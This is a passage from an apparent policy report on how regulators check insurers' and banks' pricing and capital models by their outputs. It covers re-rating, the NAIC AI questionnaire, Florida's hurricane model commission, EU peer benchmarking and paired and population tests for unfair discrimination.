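Suppose Alder uses the simple table of multipliers instead of its trees. A town driver with one accident should pay $800 × 1.3 × 1.25 = $1,300. If the policy shows $1,352, examiners record an error and ask for the reason. An employee may have entered the wrong postcode, or the software may be adding a 4% charge that Alder never filed. An unfiled charge would affect many other customers too.

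The NAIC's *Market Regulation Handbook* sets benchmark error rates of 7% for handling claims and 10% for most other practices, including rating. Examiners use the benchmarks to distinguish occasional mistakes from a general business practice. A state can still require refunds for individual errors when an insurer's error rate is below the benchmark.

These tolerances are much looser than the limits in the statistical examples above. If examiners find ten errors in a random sample of 100 policies, the sample's error rate is 10%, but the rate among all policies could plausibly be as high as 16%. A fault that affects one customer in 100 would be absent from the sample 37% of the time. Even when examiners found it, the error rate would probably be well below the benchmark. Re-rating can expose widespread overcharging, but it is a poor way to find rare faults unless examiners also investigate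 the cause of each error.

Unlike a range check, re-rating requires no judgement about what a driver ought to pay, because the filed rates determine the exact premium. But a policy therefore passes even if the rate is bad, as long as Alder applies it correctly. Examiners would find no error in customer C's premium of $1,493 if a state had approved the plan that produced it.

Examiners can re-rate a policy by hand when the filing contains a table of factors, but not when it contains hundreds of trees. To check a price from the trees, they would need a working copy of the approved model and the exact inputs Alder used for each customer. If Alder reruns its current software and reports the same price, that doesn't show that the software matches the approved model.

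### The 2026 questionnaire

Rate filings and market conduct examinations don't give regulators a full list of the AI systems an insurer uses. To fill this gap, the NAIC has been developing a set of optional questionnaires called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, formerly the AI Systems Evaluation Tool. Twelve states began piloting it in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin.

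The fifth draft, which the NAIC (2026) published in August, has four exhibits. In Exhibit A, an insurer counts the systems and models it uses in areas such as marketing, pricing and claims. Exhibit B covers how the insurer governs them, including whether people independent of the developers test them. Exhibit D covers the data they use, in 25 categories that include driving behaviour, aerial images, job history and voice analysis.

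Exhibit C comes closest to output testing. For each high-risk model, the company gives the version number, purpose, known limitations and date of the last test. It also describes how it checked the outputs for accuracy and unfair discrimination before and after launch. But the regulator receives only this description and doesn't submit any cases of its own. The company also sets the criteria for high-risk models, although regulators can ask for its full list of models and its reasoning.

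Some states added the pilot's questions to examinations they had already planned, while others sent them separately. According to minutes from the NAIC (2026), some states had not sent the questions by 1 June because they were timing them to fit their examinations. The NAIC's August papers describe problems with the questionnaire, such as unclear definitions, but report no findings on whether any insurer's model was sound.

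In a letter that the NAIC published with the draft, the American Council of Life Insurers objected to the draft's scope. It argued for leaving out generalised linear and additive models because people can understand how these models work. It cited an analysis in which the EU's insurance authority concluded that the risks of such models come mainly from governance and business practices. The council also wanted to remove Exhibit D as too burdensome.

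The NAIC kept linear models in the draft, noting that they too can cause unfair discrimination, but began counting them separately so that a regulator can decide to ask no more about them. This seems a reasonable compromise. A transparent formula can still contain an unfair factor, and someone has to read the formula to find it. But asking for the same information again adds little if a state has already reviewed the pricing model in a rate filing. The draft lets companies point to earlier submissions if they are still current.

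A larger problem is that a company's documents may not describe what it does. At the NAIC's August meeting, Edin Imsirovic of the credit-rating agency AM Best told regulators that two insurers can have the same policy but govern their systems very differently. Imsirovic suggested asking for examples in which a person overruled a system or monitoring led to a change. AM Best learns about insurers' governance mostly through conversation, and Imsirovic had seen little written documentation.

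The NAIC planned two rounds of public comment, then a vote on a final version at its *2026 Fall National Meeting* (2026), scheduled for 14–17 November in Dallas. Some pilot states have also been working on their own measures. California opened a survey of insurers' use of AI, with answers due by 30 December (Insurance Journal, *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned*, 2026). Connecticut has proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims (Rodriguez, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, 4 December 2026).

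US rate review offers little direct evidence about how well output testing works alone, because regulators who look at prices usually have the supporting documents too. The pilot could have provided some, since states were free to add their own questions. A state could have asked every participating car insurer to price the same 400 driver profiles, then compared the results with the completed questionnaires to see which faults each method found or missed.

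## What has Florida learned from testing hurricane models by their outputs?

Florida's reviewers see many more outputs from a hurricane model than state regulators usually see from a car insurance model. To win approval, a company runs standard houses, past hurricanes and invented storms through its model and reports the predicted losses. Specialists then visit the company, watch the model run and read its code.

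The state legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology in 1995, three years after Hurricane Andrew. Computer models had recently improved estimates of hurricane losses, but actuaries disagreed about which methods to trust. Under the *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology* section of the Florida Statutes, the Commission is meant to resolve these disagreements and keep improving the methods used to set insurance rates.

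An insurer filing home insurance rates in Florida must estimate hurricane losses with methods the Commission has accepted, and it can't adjust those methods. The state's Office of Insurance Regulation reviews the filing and can still reject prices based on an accepted model.

The Commission revises its standards every odd-numbered year. The latest are in the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities as of November 1, 2025* (2025). Companies had until early November 2026 to apply for review under them. The specialists will make their visits between January and April 2027, and the Commission will vote between May and July. A model needs a majority vote on every standard, and approval lasts until November 2029. Until those votes, the newest approvals are those under the 2023 standards.

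### How hurricane models differ from Alder's

A hurricane model simulates many years of storms. For each storm, it calculates the wind at every insured house, the damage that wind would do and the amount the insurer would pay. Actuaries call the average yearly payment per $1,000 of insured value the loss cost. A loss cost of $5 on a house insured for $300,000 means the insurer would pay an average of $1,500 a year, though nothing in most years.

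Meteorologists and engineers design these steps, and statisticians fit parts of the model to data, so a hurricane model is only partly learned, while Alder's is purely learned. This makes a hurricane model easier to test, because reviewers can examine the wind speeds before the damage, and they know from physics that a stronger roof shouldn't increase losses. Nobody has a comparable rule for how a postcode should affect the price of car insurance.

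Reviewers of hurricane models have much less data on real outcomes, though. Alder's customers make thousands of claims a year, whereas the Commission's reference list has only 75 hurricanes that hit Florida in 125 years. A hurricane model also estimates only the expected cost, and the insurer adds expenses and profit to set the price. Florida therefore has more experience testing the estimates behind a price than the price each customer pays.

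### County averages

On Form A-4, the company reports loss costs for every county. To calculate them, it runs standard policies, such as one with $100,000 of cover for a house and $50,000 for its contents, through its model. For each of eight types of property, including wood-frame houses, masonry houses and manufactured homes, it reports the county's lowest and highest loss costs and an average weighted by the value of the insured property.

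The Commission calls these figures "output ranges", and they show how widely the model's own results vary. Unlike Alder's regulator, which sets approved ranges, the Commission doesn't set limits for these figures, but it does expect certain patterns. Loss costs should generally be lower for masonry than for wood, for inland counties than for coastal ones, and for newer buildings than for older ones. The company has to justify any exceptions. Every valid zip code must also have a loss cost above zero.

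Here is an invented county with three zip codes:

| Zip code | Wood: loss cost | Wood: insured value | Masonry: loss cost | Masonry: insured value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inland | $2.10 | $500 million | $1.90 | $200 million |
| Middle | $3.40 | $300 million | $3.10 | $300 million |
| Coast | $6.00 | $200 million | $5.40 | $500 million |
| County average | $3.27 | | $4.01 | |

Masonry houses have lower loss costs than wood houses in every zip code, but their county average is higher, only because a larger share of them are on the coast. The county averages therefore look wrong, but the company could justify them. A county average can also look sensible when the loss cost for one zip code is wrong. Reviewers can look for such faults in Form A-1, which lists loss costs by zip code.

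One related requirement does set a numerical limit: the company must simulate enough storms that the standard error of each county result is below 2.5% of the loss cost, or about 10 cents for the masonry average above. This limits the random error from simulating a finite number of storms. It doesn't limit errors in the model's assumptions, which simulating more storms wouldn't remove, and a model that doubled every loss cost could satisfy all of these rules.

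### Changes from the last version

In Form A-5, the company compares the new model's average loss costs with those of its currently accepted model, using the same insured properties for both. It reports the percentage change for each type of property, across the state and in seven regions. There is no limit on these changes, but the company must trace them to specific revisions of the model.

Suppose the statewide average loss rises from $4.00 to $4.60, an increase of 15%. The company reports that new damage formulas raise losses by 9% and new storm frequencies raise them by 5.5%. Together these account for the whole increase, since 1.09 × 1.055 ≈ 1.15. If the company had reported only the new damage formulas, reviewers would want to know what caused the rest of the increase.

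This test is good at catching accidental changes, but it can't detect a mistake that both versions share. It may make an old mistake harder to correct, because the correction will show up as a large change that the company has to defend.

### Deductibles and stronger roofs

Form A-6 uses sets of imaginary buildings that differ in a known way. The company places each building at the same list of locations around Florida and reports the loss costs. One set contains a single-storey wooden house built in 1989, with six different deductibles (the amount the owner pays before the insurance does). These could be the results at one location:

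| Deductible | Loss cost |
|---|---|
| $0 | $5.20 |
| $500 | $5.05 |
| $1,000 | $4.92 |
| $2,000 | $4.95 |
| $5,000 | $4.30 |
| $10,000 | $3.70 |

The model fails because the loss cost rises by three cents when the deductible goes from $1,000 to $2,000. A higher deductible can't increase what the insurer pays after any storm, so it can't increase the average either. This is the same kind of test as checking that an accident doesn't lower Alder's price.

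Other sets vary the year of construction, the number of storeys and the building's strength. The weak wooden house dates from 1980 and has a gable roof, small nails and no window protection. The strong one dates from 2007 and has a hip roof, larger nails, metal straps holding the roof to the walls, and protected windows.

Because the two houses differ in so many ways, a mistake about one feature could go unnoticed. If the model wrongly adds 5% to losses for roof straps, but the other improvements halve them, the strong house still has losses 47.5% lower than the weak one. The Commission also reviews protective features individually, using separate forms. (The next form in the series, A-7, is blank in the 2025 standards.)

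The standard behind these forms includes a version of the smoothness assumption. It requires that loss costs not change significantly between places or buildings with similar risk. To help reviewers spot sudden jumps, Form A-6 includes a map of loss costs for one type of house and a graph of those costs against distance from the coast. But the standard doesn't give a numerical threshold for a "significant" change, so reviewers can't use it to work out loss costs at locations nobody tested.

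### Invented hurricanes

Form S-6 tests how the model responds to different storms. The Commission supplies 300 invented hurricanes, 100 each in categories 1, 3 and 5 of the five-category scale. The storms differ in features such as central pressure, forward speed and the distance from the centre to the strongest winds. Each crosses southern Florida from east to west over a grid with 682 points on land. Every point has the same $100,000 masonry house, built in 1995 and without shutters.

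The company reports the total damage from each storm. A sample line in the form's instructions shows a category 5 storm causing $4,767,326 of damage to houses worth $68.2 million, or 6.99% of their value. The company also reports the average loss at each point, which shows how damage falls as the storm moves inland.

The company varies all the features at once because their effects can depend on each other. For example, a drop in central pressure might add $1 million to the damage from a small storm but $3 million to the damage from a large one. If the company varied only the pressure of the small storm, it would miss most of the damage that a pressure drop can add.

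The company then calculates standardised regression coefficients to measure how strongly each feature affects losses. A coefficient of −0.8 for central pressure means that when pressure rises by one standard deviation and the other features stay the same, the loss falls by 0.8 standard deviations. Hurricanes with higher central pressure are usually weaker, so the negative sign makes sense, and a coefficient of +0.8 would suggest a fault. In a separate calculation, the company estimates how much knowing each feature's exact value would reduce the uncertainty in the losses.

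The related standards require the company to do the analysis and take "appropriate action" on the results, so a company fails if it ignores a problem or can't explain it. They don't specify acceptable losses or coefficients. Under the 2025 standards, only new applicants and companies that have made relevant changes to their wind calculations must submit the form. The Commission plans to require it from every company in 2027 and, after that, at least every second time it revises the standards.

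### Real hurricanes

Most of the forms above are for checking whether losses vary sensibly. To check whether they are about the right size, the company must also compare the model's losses with actual claims from more than two insurers, including Citizens Property Insurance Corporation, Florida's state-backed insurer. A model that doubled every loss would probably fail this comparison. The claims must include those from hurricanes Irma, Michael and Ian, as well as Helene and Milton where data are available.

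This is probably the most informative of the output tests, but the company knows which storms the test will use. It may have used claims from those same storms to develop its damage formulas. If so, a close match shows less about how the model will perform in the next hurricane.

A few well-documented storms also can't show how often hurricanes will come. The Commission lists three category 5 hurricanes that struck Florida in 125 years. If such storms occur independently and at a constant average rate, a 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from one every 200 years to one every 14. Two careful modelling companies could estimate very different rates and both be consistent with the record.

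### What the specialists look for on site

The Commission's Professional Team includes meteorologists, statisticians, structural engineers, actuaries and computer scientists. During a visit, the team supervises live runs of the model, which the Commission requires so that a company can't adjust its model just to produce good-looking results. The team also examines the data and code and checks that the written application describes the model accurately.

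Reading the code can reveal errors that are hard to see in the outputs. Suppose a programmer forgets to convert wind speeds from knots to miles per hour. One knot is 1.15 miles per hour, so the model treats a 115 mph wind as 100 mph. The predicted losses are too low everywhere, but they are still higher for coastal houses than for inland ones, and higher deductibles still reduce them. Comparing the results with past claims might expose the error, but it might not if the company fitted its damage formulas to those claims using the same wrong wind speeds. Someone checking unit conversions in the code could find the mistake, and the 2025 standards include a review of how companies verify such conversions.

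Companies let the team see this code, so trade secrets don't necessarily force a regulator to rely on outputs. The Commission found that companies were willing to reveal all their secrets if the information stayed confidential and within their control. Florida law therefore exempts these secrets from public records rules and lets the Commission discuss them in closed meetings, though it must vote in public. At the end of a visit, team members confirm that they have deleted any confidential files and notes from their computers. At closed meetings, the company hands out numbered paper copies and collects them before anyone leaves the room.

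The 2025 standards add "Code Dives", in which the company takes the team through one feature of the model from beginning to end. For example, if the company has changed how roof straps affect the modeled damage, it would show the written requirement, the code that implements it, the tests and the history of later revisions. The company prepares some of these demonstrations in advance, but the team can ask for others during the visit.

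The Commission has also added rules on artificial intelligence. A company must say where it uses AI to write or test software, which uses it prohibits, how it checks for mistakes and who is responsible. If the hurricane model itself contains machine learning, the company must document how it collected the data, trained the system and measured its performance, so Florida won't judge these learned parts by their outputs alone. The first reviews under the new rules are due in 2027, so we don't yet know how well the rules work.

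### Errors and corrections

If the review team finds that a model breaks a standard, it explains the problem but doesn't tell the company how to solve it. The company can correct the model during the visit or ask for a second review. If it still disagrees with the team, it can argue its case before the Commission or withdraw.

When the team works through problems with a company, it has to record which standards they involved. The Commission's *Professional Team Report* (2025) on the Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model, for instance, covers a three-day visit to Florida International University in May 2025. The Commission accepted the university's model under the 2023 standards. Approval applies to the model as it stood at the end of the review, which may be better than the version first submitted.

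When a company revises a submission because of an error, it must write to the Commission explaining how it discovered the error and why it happened. Researchers could use these letters to count how many errors were found through unexpected outputs and how many through reading the code. The counts would help regulators decide whether to pay for inspections.

### A hundred approvals

The Commission's list of accepted models records 100 approvals for nine organisations since 1996. Verisk has 21, while Moody's and Cotality have 20 each. Six organisations gained approval under the 2023 standards, and Insurance Journal reported that Cotality and Karen Clark & Co. were the first. Each approval covers a particular version, so updates need separate treatment. *Moody's releases Version 25 of North Atlantic Hurricane Models for insurance applications* (Mixides, 2025) reports that Moody's won approval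 on 12 June 2025. A letter from the Commission (2025) shows that Moody's asked for approval of a software platform update eight days later.

The list leaves out rejected and withdrawn models, so it doesn't give a pass rate. Even a high pass rate would be hard to interpret. Companies may build good models because they know the standards and have had decades of practice. Weaker models may also have passed because reviewers found errors that the companies then fixed, in which case a high pass rate would be a sign that the review works.

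The tests may also be too easy. The Commission defines an accurate model as one that meets its standards, so the number of approvals isn't independent evidence that the models are accurate. The Commission, not the specialists who visit companies, makes the final decision, and in November 2025 five of its 12 seats were vacant, including those for experts in meteorology, statistics and computer systems.

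Accepted models can differ a great deal. In 2011, the Commission approved version 11 of the hurricane model from RMS, which is now part of Moody's. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the new version greatly changed estimates of hurricane risk across the state. Many private insurers had moved away from the coast because they thought inland areas were safer, and the new estimates cast doubt on that belief. The Commission had also accepted earlier versions of the RMS model, so if the risk hadn't changed much, at least one accepted version must have been badly wrong about some places. The company may have learned more about hurricanes between versions, but customers would have paid prices based on the earlier estimates.

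Two companies' models can differ in the same way, because the Commission reviews each one independently and doesn't limit how much they can differ. One model might have a loss cost of $8 per $1,000 of insurance on the coast and $2 inland, and another $5 on the coast and $4 inland. In both models, loss costs are correctly higher on the coast, but the expected yearly loss for an inland house insured for $300,000 is $600 in the first and $1,200 in the second.

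Waiting to see which model is right could take a long time. If the standard deviation of yearly losses is three times their average, the standard error of the observed average after 25 years is still 60% of the true average. Reducing it to 20% would take 225 years, even if the climate and the buildings stayed the same.

The part of the model that turns wind into damage could be tested much sooner. The Commission could keep a copy of each accepted model, run it on the measured winds from the next hurricane, and compare the results with the claims. Because the copy would date from before the storm, the company couldn't have fitted it to those claims.

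## What do supervisors learn by running one test portfolio through many firms' models?

Florida tests hurricane models on imaginary houses but reviews each one separately, so two accepted models can disagree widely without anyone having to explain why. European financial supervisors look for such disagreements by asking dozens of insurers or banks to run the same list of imaginary investments through their own models. They then question firms whose results differ markedly from the others'.

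### Firms that calculate their own capital

Insurers and banks must hold capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses. Most firms calculate the minimum with a standard formula. If its supervisor approves, a firm can instead use an internal model, its own program for estimating how much it could lose. These models are partly learned, since firms fit them to past prices and defaults, but experts also choose many of the assumptions.

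Suppose an insurer has €100 million of investments. Its model simulates 10,000 ways the next year could go, and 50 of them produce a loss above €12 million. Its 99.5% value at risk is then €12 million, because a larger loss should happen in only one year in 200. EU rules base insurers' capital requirements on this measure.

If the model's estimate had been €9 million, the insurer could have used the other €3 million to expand or to pay its shareholders. Firms therefore gain from low estimates. Supervisors can't easily prove that an estimate is too low, since they would need centuries of data to see how often a one-in-200-year loss occurs. They can at least check whether other firms' models produce similar estimates.

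### The insurers' exercise

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates the EU's national insurance supervisors, makes this comparison every year. The latest edition (EIOPA, 2026), published in April, used data from the end of 2024. It covered 22 insurers from seven countries and found "moderate to significant dispersion" in some results.

EIOPA's *YE2022 Comparative Study on Market and Credit Risk Modelling* (2024) gives detailed figures for an earlier group of 20 insurers. EIOPA invented bonds, shares and properties, including 23 corporate bonds and 27 government bonds, and combined them into ten portfolios. Seven of these imitated what insurers in a particular country typically hold. Each insurer ran the portfolios through its model and reported the value at risk, which EIOPA divided by the portfolio's market value to get a "risk charge". The insurer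 in the example above has a risk charge of 12%.

EIOPA measured disagreement by ranking the risk charges for each portfolio and taking the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The gap ranged from 6.9 to 12.0 percentage points. For €100 million of investments, a 12-point gap means two fairly ordinary models differ by €12 million in their estimates of the same loss.

Results for single investments helped show where the models differed. They differed more on property than on the main share indices, and more on Italian and Spanish government bonds than on German and Dutch ones. Four models assigned almost no credit risk to any government bond.

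EIOPA also asked insurers how relevant each investment was to them, and left most insurers with no exposure to an investment out of the detailed comparisons. An insurer that never buys Irish bonds has little reason to model them well, and a strange result for those bonds would do little harm.

Supervisors from different countries discussed where each model's results fell in the distribution, then prepared feedback for the insurers and followed up where they thought it necessary. They have also used the exercise when insurers wanted to change a model or get a new one approved.

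### The banks' exercise

The European Banking Authority (EBA) does the same for banks. Its *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) covers all 43 EU banking groups with an approved internal model for market risk, the risk of losing money when prices change. The exercise used 105 instruments, combined into 168 portfolios.

The banks entered the imaginary trades on 30 January 2025 and reported a week later what each was worth. National supervisors looked into prices outside the middle half of the submissions and could ask a bank to price a trade again. The banks did not report the risk of each portfolio until June. The early check catches banks that have misread the instructions. The average spread in the prices of currency trades fell from 19% in 2024 to 3% in 2025, mainly because the EBA had clarified how to enter one type of contract. Much of the earlier disagreement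 therefore came from the wording of the test.

EBA measures spread with the formula

spread = (Q₇₅ − Q₂₅) / (Q₇₅ + Q₂₅)

where Q₂₅ and Q₇₅ are the 25th and 75th percentiles of the banks' results. If these are €86,000 and €114,000, the spread is 28/200, or 14%. Here are the averages for three measures of risk:

| Measure | What the bank estimates | Average spread | Q₇₅ divided by Q₂₅ |
|---|---|---|---|
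| Value at risk | Ten-day loss, with a 1% chance of a larger one | 14% | 1.3 |
| Stressed value at risk | The same, using data from a year of market stress | 27% | 1.7 |
| Incremental risk charge | One-year loss from defaults and downgrades, with a 0.1% chance of a larger one | 43% | 2.5 |

Some differences between banks are much larger than the averages show. For one portfolio, 23 banks reported incremental risk charges, and the highest was more than 100 times the lowest.

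Some of the spread comes from choices the rules allow. For the stressed measure, each bank picks the year of stress that suits its investments. When EBA looked only at the 22 banks that had chosen 2008–2009, the average spread for share portfolios fell from 32% to 18%. Sharing a general method made less difference. Two-thirds of the banks use historical simulation, which applies past price movements to today's investments. Among these banks, the spread in ordinary value at risk for share portfolios was 15%, compared with 18% for all banks. EBA could make these comparisons only because it had asked the banks how their models worked.

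The banks run the tests themselves, so a bank could in principle use a different model from the one that sets its capital. Companies in other industries have made similar substitutions in official tests.

### What happens to an outlier

The EBA treats a value-at-risk result as an outlier if it differs from the median for the portfolio by more than two standard deviations. It calculates the standard deviation after leaving out results below the 5th percentile and above the 95th. The EBA reports outliers to national supervisors and removes them from the benchmark, so the published spreads for value at risk don't include the most extreme results.

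Each supervisor then judges whether a bank's model overstates or understates the capital the bank needs. For the 2025 exercise, the EBA received assessments of 39 banks. Supervisors reported no significant deviation for 25 of them and accepted an explanation for another 12. Of the remaining two, one had an unjustified underestimate and the other an unjustified overestimate. Their supervisors treated both cases as low priority. Supervisors had planned or reported action at three banks, only one of which had a deadline for improving its model.

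Supervisors most often attributed a possible underestimate to a difference in method. They also cited test portfolios that didn't resemble the bank's real investments, or the bank's use of a substitute for missing data. These explanations may be sound, but the EBA publishes only how often supervisors gave each one, so outsiders can't judge how hard supervisors pressed the banks.

The EBA didn't collect internal-model results in 2026, because it expected most of these banks to switch to a standard method under new rules. It plans to resume in 2027, with new forms.

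### Setting Alder's limits from other insurers' prices

A car insurance regulator could set approved ranges the same way. This would save its actuaries a lot of work, since a computer could collect other insurers' prices for thousands of profiles.

Suppose ten insurers price the 40-year-old with the hatchback at $960, $970, $990, $1,010, $1,030, $1,050, $1,070, $1,090, $1,120 and $1,480. The median is $1,040. Without the highest and lowest prices, the standard deviation is about $51, so the EBA's rule gives a range of roughly $940 to $1,140. Nine insurers pass, and the regulator questions the one that charges $1,480.

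But suppose thieves have recently learned to start this hatchback without a key. The tenth insurer covers many of these cars and has noticed the thefts, while the other nine models rely on older claims. The only price high enough to cover the likely claims is then the tenth, which is also the one that fails. If the insurer cuts its price to $1,140 to avoid an argument, all ten will pass next year, and the comparison will not show that the prices are too low.

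Real exercises have the same weakness. In EIOPA's study of 2022 data, all 20 insurers said their property models didn't explicitly include physical risks from climate change, such as floods. *EIOPA's Year-End 2024 Study on Market and Credit Risk* (Esposito, 2026), the latest edition, reports that almost none of its firms modelled them either. Comparing the models' outputs couldn't reveal a gap that every model shared. EIOPA learned about it by asking the insurers. The first insurer to fill the gap may look too cautious beside the rest.

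The EBA similarly warns that a very low incremental risk charge may mean that a model leaves out an important risk, but that a higher charge doesn't show that a model includes all such risks.

The supervisors reply that they ask questions about outliers but don't judge a model by its distance from the median. EIOPA writes that its results "shall not be regarded as calibration targets". It sees some variety among models as healthy because variety discourages herding, in which firms all make the same choices. If every model treated the same bond as safe, insurers might all buy it and later all try to sell it at once.

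This is a good answer for the insurer that noticed the thefts, as long as the regulator listens to its explanation and the insurer doesn't give in first. It doesn't help the other nine insurers, because nobody asks them anything.

Peer comparison also works better for investments than for drivers. A bond is equally likely to default whoever owns it, so two models that disagree about that probability can't both be right. But the same driver can cost two insurers different amounts, for example because one has negotiated cheaper repairs. A regulator who used other insurers' prices as limits might therefore penalise Alder for being efficient.

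### Comparing estimates with what happened

Supervisors need evidence from outside the models to find an error that all the models share. For market risk, they count the days on which a bank loses more than its model's value at risk. With a sound model at the 99% level, such losses should occur on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year. Supervisors multiply the value at risk by at least three to set capital, and they raise the multiplier if there are too many of these days. In the 2025 exercise, 31 of the 43 banks had a multiplier above the minimum, either because they had too many such days or because a supervisor had added an extra charge.

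The banks' models disagree most about the incremental risk charge, which is also the hardest measure to check against actual losses, because a loss above it should occur only once in 1,000 years.

Defaults on ordinary loans are common enough to show within a few years whether a model's predictions were accurate. In its separate exercise on credit risk, EBA (2026) compares the default rates that banks predicted with those that occurred.

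Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, made a similar comparison with records of individual loans in Germany. Banks there had moved their loans from fixed capital rules to internal models in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the two systems. They also compared the models' predictions with later defaults.

Behn and colleagues found that banks systematically underreported risk. In an earlier version of the paper, they put the gap between predicted and actual default rates at 0.5 to 1 percentage points. With a gap of that size, 15 to 20 of 1,000 borrowers would default when the model predicted ten. Loans that banks made under the model-based rules defaulted more often and lost more money than the others, yet banks held less capital against them.

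Two other findings point to incentives as a reason the models predicted too few defaults. The underreporting was greater at banks that gained more from it. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans made under the model-based rules, which suggests that they knew these loans were riskier than their capital calculations implied. Low predictions alone would not show this, because a bank could make them in good faith, perhaps by using data from calmer years.

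The study is strong evidence that a supervisor's approval doesn't stop a company from producing convenient estimates. However, it doesn't show that output testing failed, because German supervisors had examined the models' methods and documentation before approving them. It also doesn't show that banks gave supervisors different estimates from the ones they used themselves. Banks used the low estimates to calculate their capital, so a supervisor who ran a test portfolio through an unaltered copy of the model would have seen low figures too.

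Whether those figures would have stood out depends on what the other banks reported. A bank with an unusually strong incentive to understate risk might have reported less than its peers, and a common portfolio could have exposed it. But if most of the banks had understated risk by similar amounts, the median would also have been too low, and an accurate bank might have had to explain why its estimates were so high.

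A later review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025), recommends simpler rules such as a leverage ratio, which sets minimum capital as a share of a bank's total assets. A bank can't lower this requirement by adjusting its risk estimates. But the ratio requires as much capital for a safe government bond as for a risky loan, so a bank subject only to this rule would have a reason to choose the loan.

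## Can test profiles reveal unfair discrimination?

A regulator can use test profiles to look for discrimination in two ways. A paired test changes one attribute of a driver, such as sex or birthplace, holds everything else fixed and compares the two prices. A group-average test compares what two groups pay on average, including the effects of any other differences between them. A model that passes one of these tests can still fail the other.

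### When the two tests disagree

Say that 80% of group A live in the north of Alder's state and 20% in the south, while 30% of group B live in the north and 70% in the south. Here are two models Alder could use:

| Model | A, north | A, south | B, north | B, south | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores group | $1,000 | $1,200 | $1,000 | $1,200 | $1,040 | $1,140 |
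| Gives B a discount | $1,000 | $1,200 | $900 | $1,100 | $1,040 | $1,040 |

The model that ignores group passes every paired test, because changing a driver's group doesn't change the price. Group B still pays $100 more on average, because the model uses postcode, a permitted input that acts as a proxy for group, which Alder may not use. The model with the discount produces equal averages but fails every paired test, because each B driver pays $100 less than an otherwise identical A driver.

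The $100 gap doesn't prove that the first model is unfair. If southern drivers cost Alder $200 a year more than northern ones, the $200 price difference matches the difference in cost. If they cost only $120 more, $80 of the price difference has no basis in cost, and it accounts for $40 of the gap between the groups. The regulator needs claims records to find out how much more southern drivers cost.

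### The Italian audit

Fabris, Mishler and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance*, used paired comparisons to test real companies. In 2020 they entered about 2,000 invented drivers into a popular Italian comparison website and collected quotes from nine companies. The drivers differed in gender and birthplace, and also in age, city, car, mileage and claims history. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes the data.

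Gender and birthplace both affected prices directly, despite regulations against discriminatory pricing. Drivers born abroad or in certain Italian cities often paid more. In extreme cases, a driver born in Laos could pay €1,000 more than one born in Milan. This is strong evidence that birthplace itself changed the price, because the two drivers were otherwise identical, including in mileage, car and claims history.

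It is less clear whether insurers or comparison websites were responsible. Rondina and colleagues point out in their later audit of the same market that comparison websites also customise the offers they show. A quote may therefore reflect the website's choices as well as the insurer's. The difference in quotes matters to drivers either way, since 54% of people who took out car or motorbike insurance in 2022 consulted such a website. But a regulator would have to know the cause before ordering an insurer to change its model.

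Missing quotes can also distort the comparison. For example, eight companies might charge both drivers €600, while a ninth charges the Milan-born driver €700 and refuses to quote for the driver born in Laos. The average quote would then be €611 for the Milan-born driver and €600 for the Laos-born driver, who seems to get a better deal but has one fewer company to choose from.

Paired profiles also can't show whether a permitted variable is acting as a proxy for a forbidden one. The later Italian audit used every combination of its chosen values, so each birthplace appeared equally often with each city. If Alder's regulator did the same, half of each group's profiles would have addresses in the north, and the model that ignores group would charge both groups an average of $1,100. The test would miss the real gap of $100, however many such profiles the regulator submitted.

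### Running every model on the same people

To find that gap, the regulator needs profiles in which group and postcode are related as they are among real people. *Big Data and Discrimination* (Gillis and Spiess, 2019) proposes a controlled test of lenders' pricing rules. A regulator would choose a population of borrowers, run each lender's rule on it and compare the prices for different groups. Using the same population for every lender makes the results comparable. A lender can hand over a pricing algorithm for testing before it prices any loans, whereas a human loan officer's decisions are hard to test in advance.

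The proposal responds to laws that restrict what lenders may consider when setting prices. Lawmakers wrote many of these rules with human discretion in mind, and Gillis and Spiess argue that the rules give little guidance on complex statistical models. In a simulation based on real mortgage data, they found that limiting a model's inputs could have little effect on the gap between groups or even widen it. Gillis's *The Input Fallacy* (2022) argues that regulators should pay less attention to inputs and more to the resulting prices.

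Removing an input from a car insurance model could widen the price gap between groups. Suppose postcodes raise group B's average price by $100 relative to group A's, but group B drives fewer miles, which lowers it by $70 and leaves a gap of $30. If Alder stops asking about distance, B drivers lose most of the benefit of driving less, and the gap could rise towards $100.

The result of the test depends heavily on the population. Here is the model that ignores group, run on three different ones:

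| Population | Share of A in north | Share of B in north | Average for A | Average for B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All drivers in the state | 80% | 30% | $1,040 | $1,140 | $100 |
| Alder's customers | 90% | 80% | $1,020 | $1,040 | $20 |
| An even mix of invented drivers | 50% | 50% | $1,100 | $1,100 | $0 |

With a tolerance of $50, the same model fails on the state's drivers and passes on the other two populations.

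Alder's prices affect who becomes a customer, which weakens any argument that the test should use its customers because they pay those prices. If Alder raised the southern price to $1,500, nearly all of its southern customters might leave. Suppose that none of its remaining group A customers were southern, and 2% of its remaining group B customers were. The gap among customers would then fall to $10, while the gap among all the state's drivers would rise to $250. Alder could therefore improve its result on a test of customers by driving people away. This is a strong reason for the regulator to choose the population and keep it fixed.

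A statewide population has problems too, because an insurer that covers only vintage cars could fail the test over prices it would never charge anyone. The regulator could restrict the test to drivers whom the insurer might plausibly cover, but the regulator would have to set that limit, because insurers could otherwise exclude the groups they overcharge.

The population must also include every input the model uses. If Alder starts pricing on how hard people brake, using scores from a phone app, the regulator won't have those scores for most drivers. Assigning them at random would break any link between braking and group, so the test could no longer show whether braking acts as a proxy for group. The regulator would have to collect the scores from a sample of drivers or ask insurers for them.

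A fixed population stops each company from choosing the comparison that suits it, though it doesn't settle what counts as fair. The regulator can also keep the individual prices and recalculate the averages for other mixes of drivers without running the model again, but it should decide which mixes matter before it sees the results.

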